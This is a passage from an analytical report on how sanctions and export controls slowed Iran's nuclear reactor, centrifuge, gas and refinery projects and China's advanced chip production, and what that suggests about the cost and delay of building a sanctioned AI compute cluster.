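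The finished reactor has a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, about 42% of what the shah ordered. Russia started building another reactor at the site in 2017, and by June 2022 the work was 28 months behind schedule. Iran still depends on Russia for the first reactor's fuel. Vaez and Sadjadpour note that if Iran made its own fuel, it would infringe Russian design rights and lose the plant's safety and performance guarantees.

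### What the Bushehr cost figures count

Published estimates of Bushehr's cost range from $5 billion to $11 billion, mainly because they count different things. Iran keeps the actual cost secret and refused to give a detailed report even to members of the parliamentary budget committee.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $5 billion | Completing the reactor, which appears to mean the Russian phase alone |
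| $8–11 billion | Total construction |
| Almost $11 billion | The original values of the German and Russian contracts, converted to 2013 dollars |

The first two figures come from *The immense cost of Iran's nuclear program* (Kasraie, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW. Kasraie reports that the $5 billion is about five times the initial projection, which fits a Russian contract of roughly $1 billion. If the figure is in 2011 dollars, adjusting for American inflation since 1995 lowers the ratio to about 3.4, an overrun of 240%, compared with an average of 95% for this type of reactor. Vaez and Sadjadpour are unconvinced by some Iranian officials' claim that the plant cost only 10% more than planned. The $8–11 billion is an estimate by Umud Shokri, an energy strategist at George Mason University.

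The figure of almost $11 billion is not very reliable. Vaez and Sadjadpour reached it by adding the $4.3 billion German contract of 1975 to the $1.24 billion Russian one of 1995, using inflation and exchange rates from Iran's central bank. In the same study, they value the German contract alone at nearly $21 billion in 2012 dollars. The two conversions can't both be right, and neither measures what Iran spent, because Iran never paid the German contract in full.

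The study also contains a better starting point for estimating the reactor's cost. Iran had paid Kraftwerk Union 5.5 billion deutschmarks by the time work stopped, or $9.6 billion in 2012 dollars by the study's conversion. The Russian contract adds about $1.9 billion, adjusted for US inflation, for a total of $11.5 billion, which happens to be close to the study's headline figure. If the Russian phase cost $5 billion, the total would be nearer $15 billion.

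At $11.5 billion, Bushehr cost about two and a half times as much per kilowatt of capacity as a normal reactor around 2009. Part of the money went to a second, unfinished reactor, so the difference is not a price premium in the sense used for the other projects. The total excludes the cost of tying up that money for decades. At a real interest rate of 3%, $9.6 billion invested in 1979 would have grown to about $25 billion by 2011.

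### From imported parts to domestic manufacture

Iran started its enrichment programme in 1985. Two years later it received drawings and some components from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had stolen centrifuge designs from a European company. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021), an Iran Watch study, cites a finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that Iran obtained about 2,000 components and some partly assembled units between 1985 and 2002. Iran bought some through Khan's network and some directly.

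An Iranian opposition group exposed the secret plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran then suspended enrichment for much of the period from late 2003 to early 2006 while it negotiated with European governments. The first group of 164 centrifuges began producing enriched uranium in the spring of 2006, 21 years after the programme began, although Iran had run small undeclared tests earlier.

Growth was much faster after that. Iran Watch gives counts from IAEA reports for most of the following years, and Voûte and Lincy give the figures for 2021.

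| Date | Basic machines at Natanz | Better models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 164 | None |
| November 2007 | 2,952 running | None |
| November 2009 | 8,692 installed, 3,936 running | A few in tests |
| November 2012 | 10,414 installed, about 9,200 running | Tests only |
| November 2013 | 15,420 installed, about 8,900 running | 1,008 installed in the main plant, none running |
| February 2016 | 5,060 installed, the limit under the 2015 nuclear deal | Research only |
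| August 2021 | About 6,000 running, including those at a second plant, Fordow | More than 1,500 installed, most of them running |

Iran had designed the main hall at Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges. In November 2013, after 28 years, the basic centrifuges it was running amounted to only about 18% of that number. But Iran had added 5,000 basic centrifuges in the previous twelve months, under the heaviest sanctions it had ever faced, so it evidently no longer had much trouble making them.

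The 2015 deal lifted many sanctions in return for limits on enrichment, so the fall to 5,060 centrifuges was a political choice. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. In November 2024, Iran announced plans for more than 6,000 additional centrifuges. There is no public total for all its plants just before the attacks in June 2025.

### How much did shortages slow Iran down?

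The evidence that shortages held Iran back is strongest for its more advanced centrifuges. Iran received drawings for one such model in the mid-1990s but did not begin testing its own versions until 2008. It installed the first ones in the main plant in 2013 and began production with them in November 2020, about 25 years after it got the drawings. Voûte and Lincy conclude that trade restrictions and sanctions slowed this work. They cite a 2011 UN report that listed critical items Iran could not yet make itself.

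Shortages can't explain the whole 25 years, and they matter most for 2002 to 2013. Iran did not assign a company to work on the design until 2002, and from 2014 an interim agreement and then the 2015 deal kept the better models out of production. Sabotage also interrupted the programme. At Natanz, the Stuxnet computer virus damaged about 20% of the centrifuges around 2010, and an explosion in July 2020 destroyed almost three-quarters of the main assembly hall.

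Voûte and Lincy think that by 2021 the items on the UN list were probably no longer obstacles, because Iranian factories had learned to make many of them. However, Iran had 1,008 centrifuges of one improved type in 2013 and 1,044 in 2021, so the 2021 machines may largely have been the same ones brought out of storage rather than newly made.

The evidence that export controls held Iran back is weaker for its basic centrifuges. Vaez and Sadjadpour wrote in early 2013 that Iran could not run more than 12,000 at Natanz, mainly because export controls denied it rare materials. By that November, Iran had installed 15,420 and left more than 6,000 of them idle. A shortage of materials might have kept Iran from building centrifuges, but it is a poor explanation for leaving finished ones idle. Frequent breakdowns or a wish to hold some capacity in reserve for negotiations seem more likely.

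No one can say how much extra Iran paid. Vaez and Sadjadpour put the cost of the plants that process and enrich uranium at roughly $1 billion, but they based that estimate on similar plants in other developing countries, so it reflects more or less normal prices and can't be used to measure a premium. Iran must have paid more than the estimate, since it also built dummy buildings, bunkers and air defences. Small plants are expensive even without sanctions. Brazil's cost about three times as much per unit of capacity as a large commercial one in New Mexico.

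### Kemp's argument that export controls cannot stop a basic programme

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that technology controls can no longer stop a determined state from building centrifuges. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials.

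Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) summarises Kemp's argument that access to centrifuge technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because the machines stayed the same while ordinary states' industrial abilities kept improving. He says fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. He adds that a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect, and concludes that governments should put more effort into changing states' motives and rely less on denying them equipment.

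Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, took Kemp's argument seriously in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but noted that the question had divided American specialists since 1945 and that one article was unlikely to settle it. Iran's record supports Kemp's main point, since the country went on to make thousands of basic centrifuges under sanctions. It gives less support to his stronger claim that a state needs no foreign help, because Iran started with a stolen design and imported components. Iran's slow progress on better models also suggests that controls still matter for more advanced centrifuges.

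### Does the argument apply to advanced chips?

Kemp's argument depends on the required level of performance staying fixed. A centrifuge design from the 1960s enriches uranium as well today as it did then, and a government that wants a bomb does not need its machines to be as good as anyone else's. But a frontier cluster has to match its rivals, and at the seven-month doubling rate that Epoch AI found, the record for a single site would grow nearly 400-fold in five years. If a country took 21 years to learn to make today's best accelerator, the chip would be obsolete for frontier use by then.

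Advanced chips are also far harder to make than centrifuges. Many countries can manage the good metalworking and careful assembly that a basic centrifuge needs, but a leading accelerator requires a factory costing tens of billions of dollars and machines that only a few companies can build. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Even China, with a far larger industrial base than Iran's, has had trouble replacing them.

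A small enrichment plant may be enough for a weapons programme, while a gigawatt cluster needs about 256,000 accelerators. Their power supply and cooling would be much harder to hide than a centrifuge hall.

However, part of the argument applies to older chips. The computing power of a ten-year-old accelerator is fixed, so more countries will be able to match it as their industries improve. Export controls that aim to keep a particular level of AI out of reach would therefore weaken over time, especially if better software lets developers reach that level with fewer chips. Controls that aim to keep an operator several years behind the leaders would be less affected. An operator that can neither make advanced chips nor get them from China would have to buy restricted ones through intermediaries, as Iran once bought its components.

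### Hymans on why state projects take so long

The political scientist Jacques Hymans examined the speed of nuclear weapons projects in his essay *Botching the Bomb* and his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, both published in 2012. All seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more have launched projects since, and by 2012 only three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average. Projects slowed even though the necessary knowledge and equipment became easier to find.

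Hymans attributes some of the slowdown to export controls but most of it to bad management. The early projects were mostly in states with strong institutions, where leaders set a goal and let scientists decide how to reach it. Many later ones were run under rulers who imposed impossible deadlines, promoted people for loyalty and set rival teams against each other. Engineers under such rulers hide mistakes or leave. An average based on three successes is weak evidence, but the number of outright failures is stronger evidence.

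Iran's enrichment programme is consistent with this explanation. It had centrifuge drawings by 1987, yet Voûte and Lincy report that serious work on the basic centrifuge began only in the late 1990s. The UN did not impose sanctions until December 2006, after the first 164 centrifuges were already running. Export controls and American pressure on suppliers existed before then, but they were lighter than the sanctions under which Iran went from 164 centrifuges to nearly 3,000 in twenty months. Something other than the strength of the sanctions must therefore have determined the pace. Organisation and the loss of trained people after the revolution are both good candidates.

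Hymans and Kemp answer different questions but largely agree. If the basic technology is within most states' reach, as Kemp argues, the long delays Hymans describes must come mainly from how those states run their projects. An AI cluster also depends on competent management, because the builder has to coordinate chips, power, cooling and software that arrive at different times. A private body might manage one better than a badly run state, since it can hire whom it likes and its engineers can quit. But it couldn't support a failing project for decades the way Iran did through its atomic energy agency, which was receiving about $300 million a year by the early 2010s.

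### The $100 billion cost of being sanctioned

Vaez and Sadjadpour estimate that the nuclear programme cost Iran well over $100 billion in lost foreign investment and oil revenue. Foreign companies had cancelled energy contracts worth as much as $60 billion by 2010, and Iran's oil revenue was up to $40 billion lower in 2012 than in 2011. Oil exports had fallen from 2.5 million barrels a day to 0.9 million by September 2012, as Europe banned imports of Iranian crude and stopped insuring the tankers. The cancelled contracts and the fall in revenue, the two largest figures in their account, add up to as much as $100 billion. Their estimate is higher because they think the loss of investment had grown several times larger by 2013.

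This money is income and investment that Iran's oil and gas industry lost because other governments objected to the programme, and none of it was spent on a reactor or a centrifuge. Iran would have lost about the same amount if its enrichment plants had cost half as much or had not worked at all. Bushehr and the enrichment plants together cost roughly $12 billion, and adding the oil and gas losses to that figure would make building under sanctions look about nine times as expensive as it was.

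The estimate also overstates the loss. A cancelled $60 billion investment costs a country less than $60 billion, because the foreign companies would have taken part of the profit. Some of the unsold oil also stayed in the ground and can be sold later. Kasraie mentions estimates of $2 trillion to $3 trillion in direct losses from sanctions but gives no method. Totals that large must cover a longer period and much more of the economy, and they are too vague to use here.

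Whether an AI operator should count such losses depends on why it is under sanctions. Russia is already sanctioned because of its war in Ukraine, so a new cluster would add little to its losses. A state sanctioned because of its cluster would have to count lost trade as part of the cluster's cost, and for an oil exporter that loss could easily exceed the $40 billion cost of a gigawatt site. A private operator has no oil exports to lose, but its owners may have other businesses that banks and customers would abandon.

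### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June and struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, according to *US and Israeli strikes on Iran* (2025), a timeline by the British research group BASIC. Fordow lies deep inside a mountain, and the Americans used bunker-penetrating bombs. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except a new one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown.

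Iran had told the IAEA about that plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The extent of the additional damage is unclear. *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, calls nuclear damage the hardest kind to assess, because much of the programme is underground and Iran has reasons to hide both what it lost and what survived. Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025. At an IAEA meeting on 19 November 2026, the United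 States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

The Bushehr reactor is not among the plants reported destroyed, but the fighting showed how much it still depends on Russia. Rosatom evacuated staff, and only 25 of its specialists were on site in early August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). Rosatom's chief executive said that month that a full return would depend on a final ceasefire agreement between the United States and Iran, Anadolu Agency's *Rosatom* reported. The number of specialists on site had reached 135 by October, he told the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

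Iran depends less on foreigners for enrichment than for Bushehr. After the first strikes, Iran Watch (2025) expected experienced Iranian contractors to do most of any rebuilding. Israel killed several senior nuclear scientists in 2025, so Iran lost some expertise as well as buildings. Domestic manufacture makes a programme easier to restart, but it did not protect the plants from attack.

The usual measures of delay, cost and output leave out the risk of attack. A gigawatt data centre would be easier to find than Fordow and much easier to damage, because it needs large cooling equipment and substations in the open. Commercial property insurance normally excludes war, so the owner would bear the loss. For a $39.5 billion site, each percentage point of annual risk of destruction by attack adds an expected loss of about $400 million a year. For a state with nuclear weapons or strong air defences,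 that risk might be close to zero. A private body would depend entirely on its host's ability to deter an attack.

The operator could protect its trained AI models against the destruction of the site by storing copies elsewhere, since each model is a set of files that fits on a few hard drives. The operator would still need other accelerators to run the models on a large scale or to train new ones.

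## Iran's gas fields, LNG plant and refinery

The government also backed Iran's oil and gas projects, but they were a lower priority than the nuclear programme and needed far more foreign equipment. South Pars, the country's main gas field, came into production in stages, most of them years late. A refinery at Bandar Abbas opened seven years late and now makes more gasoline than planned. A plant at Tombak that was meant to export LNG is about half built and does not appear to have produced any.

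### South Pars with and without foreign builders

South Pars is Iran's share of the world's largest gas reservoir, which lies under the Persian Gulf and extends into Qatari waters. Iran divided it into 24 phases, most with similar platforms, pipelines and onshore gas-cleaning plants. Because different contractors built similar facilities over 25 years, the effect of losing foreign contractors is easier to see here than at a one-off project.

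Foreign oil companies led several of the early phases. Total signed the contract for phases 2 and 3 in 1997, and gas began to flow in 2002. According to the trade magazine E&P, phases 4 and 5, led by the Italian company Eni, took 68 months, and a comparable project in Qatar took 63.

Sanctions then drove most foreign companies away. AFP (2010) reported that on 15 June 2010 Iran signed contracts worth $21 billion with three groups of domestic firms for phases 13, 14, 19 and 22 to 24. The government promised to finish the phases in 35 months, but none came close, judging by MEED Projects' *POGC*, a dated log of the field's development. The contract dates for phases 12 and 19 come from MEED's *Iran completes phase 12 of South Pars gas development* (2015) and Zawya (2015).

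| Phases | Builders | Contract | Milestone | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Led by Total | 1997 | First gas, 2002 | About 4.5 |
| 4–5 | Led by Eni | 2000 | Completion | 5.7 |
| 12 | Domestic | July 2005 | Handover, August 2015 | 10.1 |
| 15–16 | Norwegian-led group, then domestic | 2006 | First platform running, November 2014 | 8–9 |
| 19 | Domestic | June 2010 | First gas, March 2016 | 5.8 |
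| 13 and 22–24 | Domestic | June 2010 | Main works complete, April 2019 | 8.8 |
| 14 | Domestic | June 2010 | Refinery complete, June 2022 | 12 |

The milestones differ, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the averages show the same pattern. *How Much Have Delayed Oil and Gas Projects Cost Iran?* (Gholipour, 2021) reports an average delay of 24 months for projects with foreign contractors and 65 months for those with Iranian ones. The figures cover about 24 gas-refinery projects. They come from the state company that oversees the field, via an Iranian academic study, *Historical Analysis of the Causes of Delay in Oil Industry Projects* (Behboud, Zarei and colleagues).

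Gholipour also puts the losses from delay at $3.6 trillion or more. Behboud and colleagues give the same number as the value of all the zone's projects, so it is not a credible estimate of those losses.

The late phases did work, and production at South Pars rose from 9.9 billion cubic feet a day in 2013 to 24.7 billion (about 700 million cubic metres) in 2020, according to the oil minister's figures in Argus Media. Iran had sanctions relief for about two of those years, from January 2016 to 2018, but domestic contractors did most of the building.

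### Phase 11 and the departures of Total and CNPC

Iran negotiated with Total over Phase 11 for several years in the 2000s but could not agree on terms. In 2009 it gave a $4.7 billion contract to the Chinese state company CNPC instead. CNPC had still not started work in the Gulf by 2012, the Iran Times reported, and Iran ended the contract that year. The project passed to Petropars, a state-owned Iranian contractor, which had no money for it and no foreign partner, largely because of sanctions. Iran then put it on hold, according to Argus Media's *First gas from Iran's South Pars phase 11 imminent* (2023).

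The nuclear deal of 2015 brought the foreign companies back. In mid-2017 Total (50.1%), CNPC (30%) and Petropars (19.9%) signed a $4.88 billion contract for Phase 11 and planned to produce gas from 2021. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, and Total left the project that August. CNPC took over Total's stake, stopped investing and withdrew in October 2019. A Chinese replacement had now failed twice, first under its own contract and then as Total's successor.

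Petropars started drilling in December 2020. To produce the first gas, it moved the top of a platform from Phase 12 to Phase 11 instead of building a new platform, and installed it on 28 June 2023, as Petropars' *Countdown to Hydrocarbon Exploitation in Phase 11* (2023) describes. Production began that August from four wells, at 15 million cubic metres a day. That was 27% of the planned output of 56 million from 24 wells, according to Enerdata's figures for the plan. Production started about two years after Total's target and 14 years after CNPC's contract.

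Iran probably gained less than 15 million cubic metres, because a platform was moved out of Phase 12. An AI operator could similarly open a new site on schedule by moving accelerators from an old one, without adding any computing power overall.

Phase 11 was still producing far below its target in March 2025, according to *Sanctions-hit Iran turns to local firms to boost vital gas production* (Khatinoglu, 2025). Khatinoglu writes for Iran International, an exile broadcaster hostile to the government, but Iran's state newspaper also describes slow progress. *Shades of Iran's gas supremacy over Qatar* (Iran Daily, 2024) reports that construction of the steel base for one of the phase's own platforms began only in June 2024.

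### The same reservoir in Qatar

Iran no longer trails Qatar in gas volume. It produced 276 billion cubic metres in 2024 (BOE Report, 2026), and Khatinoglu puts South Pars's share at about 70%. South Pars therefore produces about 190 billion cubic metres a year, compared with roughly 170 to 180 billion for Qatar in normal times.

Qatar earns far more from its gas than Iran does. It used its side of the field to build an LNG industry with a capacity of 77 million tonnes a year, according to Argus Media's *Tehran touts LNG project plans*. At $11 per mmBtu, the benchmark price when Arctic LNG 2 sold its first cargo, that much LNG would bring in about $44 billion a year. Iran consumes 94% of its gas at home, mostly at heavily subsidised prices, and exports the rest by pipeline.

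### Iran LNG at Tombak

Iran planned three large LNG plants in the early 2000s. Total and Shell led two of them and abandoned both early. Iran's state oil company led the third, Iran LNG, which was to have two trains and a capacity of 10.8 million tonnes a year. It hired the German company Linde for the liquefaction equipment, under a contract the Financial Tribune dates to 2008.

Builders reported that the plant was 50% complete in 2012, when sanctions stopped Linde's work. It was still just under 50% complete in September 2023, according to Argus Media's *Iran says progress on revived LNG project near 50pc* (2023). Iran had by then revived the project and hoped to finish it by mid-2025, but Iran appears not to have exported any LNG since.

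Iran had built the LNG plant's storage tanks and the connections that bring in gas, but not the liquefaction unit, a manager at the state gas export company told Natural Gas World. The first phase also included docks and a 1,100-megawatt power plant, Karimov reported for the Azerbaijani news agency Trend. Iran had bought the licences and some of the equipment, but Linde could not deliver the equipment. Linde is a leading maker of the huge heat exchangers in which gas liquefies, and only a few other companies make them. Arctic LNG 2, by contrast, started under sanctions, largely because most of the foreign machinery for its first train had arrived before the ban.

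Sanctions relief in 2016 did not get the LNG plant finished. Argus Media's *Linde to deliver liquefaction technology to Iran* (2015) had reported that Iran expected the equipment as early as that year. Iran held talks with BP, Shell and Total about investing, but the United States reimposed sanctions before any of them committed. Two years of relief were probably too short for a plant that also needed about $2.5 billion more and long-term buyers, especially when investors feared that the relief would not last.

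Supplying gas to Iranian homes and power stations required only wells, treatment plants and pipelines, which Iranian contractors could build or buy. EIA's *Despite sanctions, Iran's dry natural gas production grew steadily* (2021) reports that sanctions did not affect domestic demand, which drove most of the growth in production. Phase 12, for instance, opened without the LNG plant that was supposed to take its gas, and supplied the national grid instead.

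Iran had spent $2.5 billion on the LNG plant, according to Azernews. A gigawatt data centre without accelerators would be just as useless and more expensive, with the buildings, power equipment and cooling costing about $12.7 billion on Bernstein's estimates. An operator that is unsure it can get chips therefore has good reason to secure them before building.

### The Persian Gulf Star refinery

The Persian Gulf Star refinery at Bandar Abbas turns condensate, a light oil that comes up with the gas at South Pars, into gasoline and other fuels. It has three units with a combined capacity of 360,000 barrels a day. Iran considered it vital because sanctions threatened its gasoline imports.

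Construction began in 2007, and Iran originally wanted the refinery running by 2010. The contractors included an Italian company, Snamprogetti. Early on, the owners had raised only $500 million of the $1.6 billion they needed and expected the oil ministry to provide the rest, according to MEED's *Condensates facility delayed after $1bn funding issue*. The first unit started in April 2017, about seven years late. An average overrun for a fossil-fuel power station would have added only about one year to a three-year plan.

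Even then, the refinery's reformer, the unit that turns low-grade naphtha into a component of gasoline, was not working, so Iran exported the naphtha and kept importing gasoline, the oil newsletter MEES reported. Gasoline deliveries began that June, and President Rouhani opened the third unit in February 2019. By October 2025 the refinery was making 42 million litres of gasoline a day, according to Energy Press' *Get to know the Persian Gulf Star Refinery, the largest gasoline producer* (2025). The plan was for 36 million, so its output share, measured by gasoline, is about 117%.

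Offshore Technology puts the refinery's cost at about $3.4 billion. That is slightly more than double the earlier figure of $1.6 billion, which may have covered only part of the work. The delay cost at least as much as the construction. More than a year before the refinery opened, an executive at one of the investors estimated the lost profit at $3–4 billion, according to Financial Tribune's *Persian Gulf Star Refinery to Go on Stream in January*.

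Pensioners and the state carried much of the risk. An investment company owned 49% of the refinery, the oil industry's pension fund 33% and the state refining company 18%. The oil ministry's news agency, Shana, reported that Khatam al-Anbiya, the construction company of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, worked on the project and put in 200 billion rials. That was $6–8 million at the exchange rates of the time, or about 0.2% of the project's cost, so the company contributed mainly as a builder.

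### Khatam al-Anbiya as a sanctioned contractor

Khatam al-Anbiya says it directly employs about 200,000 people, according to Eghtesad Online's *Khatam al Anbiya to Operationalize Projects Worth 28b*. The United Nations sanctioned it on 9 June 2010, and six days later its consortium won part of the $21 billion in South Pars contracts.

A contractor already under sanctions has less reason to leave when the pressure increases, but it brings its own restrictions to every project. Khatam al-Anbiya took over phases 15 and 16 in 2006, reportedly without a tender, and withdrew in July 2010 because of new sanctions. The phases were already in trouble by then. A group led by the Norwegian company Aker Kvaerner had abandoned them, and the trade magazine OGN cites an Iranian news agency that blamed a two-year delay on repeated withdrawals by foreign and Iranian contractors.

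A private AI operator might find a similar builder in a sanctioned country, but other suppliers might refuse to deal with the site.

### Equipment that Iran could and could not replace

Iranian firms eventually managed to drill the wells and build the pipelines, the smaller platforms and the gas-treatment plants. These technologies are decades old, many companies sell the parts, and Iranian engineers had worked on the early phases alongside foreign contractors. The Iranian firms were slow at first, but some became faster, and Phase 19 took about as long as Eni's phases had.

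The field needs large offshore compressors because the natural pressure that pushes its gas ashore has been falling since about 2023. Without them, it will lose roughly 10 billion cubic metres of output a year. Half of the 2017 contract for Phase 11 was for a 20,000-ton platform with two 60-megawatt compressors. Natural Gas World reports that when CNPC left, the oil minister admitted that Iran had no experience of such work but said it had to rely on local companies. According to Iran International, the platform was beyond CNPC's abilities too.

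In March 2025 Iran signed a $17 billion contract with four domestic groups, including Petropars and Khatam al-Anbiya. They plan to use many smaller platforms of 4,000 to 5,000 tons and compressors of about 30 megawatts, half the size of those in the Total design. S&P Global reports that the field needs 56 of these compressors. Novatek similarly replaced large American turbines with many small Chinese ones, but it could buy them ready-made. Khatinoglu notes that Iran has never built even the smaller platforms.

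Few companies make liquefaction units or the largest compressors, and almost all of them do business in the United States or depend on companies that do. A newcomer also has little chance to practise, because a failed attempt costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Both problems are more severe for leading AI accelerators.

### How much of the delay was mismanagement?

Khatam al-Anbiya claimed that sanctions had caused most of the overruns on its South Pars work, but Iran's oil ministry blamed mismanagement. *A system dynamics model to investigate the effect of mismanagement* tested the two claims with a computer simulation of the project that tracked how errors create rework. It found that mismanagement could have caused about 2.5 years of delay and $3.6 billion in extra costs.

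Independent evidence supports the ministry's view. Iran gave a domestic firm a $1 billion contract for Phase 1 in 1994, long before the UN sanctions. MEED reported in 1999 that the firm had made little progress and that its successor, Petropars, had also been slow to start. Phase 1 did not produce gas until 2004, so it took as long as Phase 12 did under much heavier sanctions. Political appointments did not help. Energy Intelligence's *Iran* reported that a new head of the company overseeing South Pars had no experience managing energy projects, and it predicted that more contracts would go to President Ahmadinejad's allies.

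The phases signed in June 2010 faced the same sanctions but took between six and twelve years, so sanctions alone can't explain the range. Funding shortages explain some of it. According to MEED Projects, Iran sold bonds for South Pars at 16% interest in 2010 and 20% by early 2012, and contractors were still waiting for funds in mid-2011.

However, the simulation can't fully separate mismanagement from sanctions. Iran used inexperienced contractors because the experienced ones had left. The managers Behboud and colleagues interviewed blamed different things in different periods, from turnover at the ministry to sanctions and the emigration of skilled workers. According to Gholipour, they also regretted that Iran had not stocked up on compressors, pumps and control systems during the sanctions relief of 2015 to 2018.

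Projects with Iranian contractors ran an average of 41 months later than those with foreign ones. If the simulation's 30 months of delay from mismanagement were typical, roughly 11 months would remain for the direct effects of sanctions, such as slow payments and missing parts. Counting the contractors' inexperience as an effect of sanctions would bring the total back to 41 months. The 11-month figure is more relevant to an operator that already has a competent team.

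Sanctions raised the prices of ordinary goods moderately. Bolou and Jahanara (2018), in *Investigating the Impact of Sanctions on Expenditures on Development of South Pars*, estimate that from 2011 to 2013 intermediaries' fees added 17% to costs compared with 2003, and money transfers 5%. A buyer who paid both would have paid about 23% more. The two found no significant difference between domestic and foreign contractors' costs on 18 activities, but only after adjusting for those charges and for inflation. Jahanara appears to have worked for Petropars, which had an interest in that result.

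### The restored UN sanctions and the 2026 war

UN sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, including the 2010 measures against Khatam al-Anbiya. The sanctions restrict finance, shipping and insurance but do not ban oil exports. Shokri expected them to raise transaction costs and discourage long-term investment but leave export volumes much the same. The sanctions' effect on construction is hard to measure because war broke out again five months later.

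Israel hit Phase 14 of South Pars in June 2025. It attacked the field again on 18 March 2026 and halted two refineries with a combined capacity of 100 million cubic metres a day, according to the Wikipedia article *South Pars/North Dome Gas-Condensate field*. According to early reports, the damaged sections accounted for nearly 12% of Iran's gas production.

Repairs have gone faster than the original construction. Iranian officials said in late August that 40% of the damaged capacity was back, but that full rebuilding would take at least two years (Ahmed, *Iran says 40% of capacity at its giant gas field has been restored*, 2026). The figure was 50% by late September (Offshore Engineer, *Iran Restores Half of Damaged South Pars Gas Field Capacity*, 2026). In early December, Press TV's *Rebuilding under fire* (2026) said that Iran had restored 100 million cubic metres a day and was producing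 about 700 million a day nationally, roughly 7% less than its 2024 average.

All these figures come from Iranian officials or state media, who want the country to look resilient. Some repairs may also be temporary, which would explain the two-year estimate. But Iranian contractors have spent more than twenty years learning to build the technology that was damaged, so they could plausibly restart many of these plants within months.

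## China's production of advanced chips under export controls

China has had more success replacing foreign chips than Iran had replacing foreign liquefaction units, and has gone further towards making its own advanced chips than any other country under export controls. Huawei designs AI accelerators called Ascends, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures most of the new ones. An operator cut off from Nvidia could buy them without breaking Chinese law, though the US government argues that using them breaks American law.

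The United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019, and TSMC stopped making its chips in September 2020. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre-generation chip made by SMIC. TSMC had first mass-produced chips of that generation in 2018, so Huawei had taken three years to find a substitute that was five years behind TSMC. The Star's *Huawei, once hobbled by US sanctions, passes 100 million Kirin chip milestone* (2026) shows how much Huawei's phone chip production has grown since.

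Chinese chipmakers have much more trouble getting machines and memory than money. Unlike Novatek and Rosatom, they can still raise money at home. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), enough to build a one-gigawatt cluster. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in further support. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM* forecast that the memory maker CXMT's share sale would be the largest by any Chinese semiconductor company.

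### Printing fine circuits without the best machines

To print circuits, a chipmaker coats a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across, with a light-sensitive film and uses a mask and a set of lenses or mirrors to project a pattern of light onto it. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and another machine etches the pattern into the material underneath. An advanced chip needs dozens of these layers, and each must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

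The wavelength of the light used to print a chip limits how fine its pattern can be. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure. The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart ("7-nanometre" is a trade name rather than a measurement), which is too close together for a single DUV exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print such wires in one exposure. The Dutch government has never let ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines, ship one to China.

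SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines several times on the same layer, a method called multipatterning. It prints every other line, then prints the ones in between. Chips with finer features need three or four passes for some layers. Every pass takes machine time and adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip. If 20 extra steps each spoil 1% of the chips, 18% fewer chips survive.

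SMIC is also slower, taking about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC's engineers must therefore wait much longer to learn whether a change to the process has worked.

Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

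### What yield does to the cost of a chip

Yield is the share of chips that work. Defects land roughly at random on a wafer, so a large die (a piece of silicon cut from the wafer) is more likely to contain one than a small die. If a wafer has D defects per square centimetre and a die covers A square centimetres, the share of dies without a defect is about e^(−D×A).

Epoch AI's example of a 137 mm² phone chip assumes a 70% yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same defect rate to larger dies and assumes a processed wafer costs $10,000.

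| Die | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 | $31 |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 | $200 |
| Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 | $700 |
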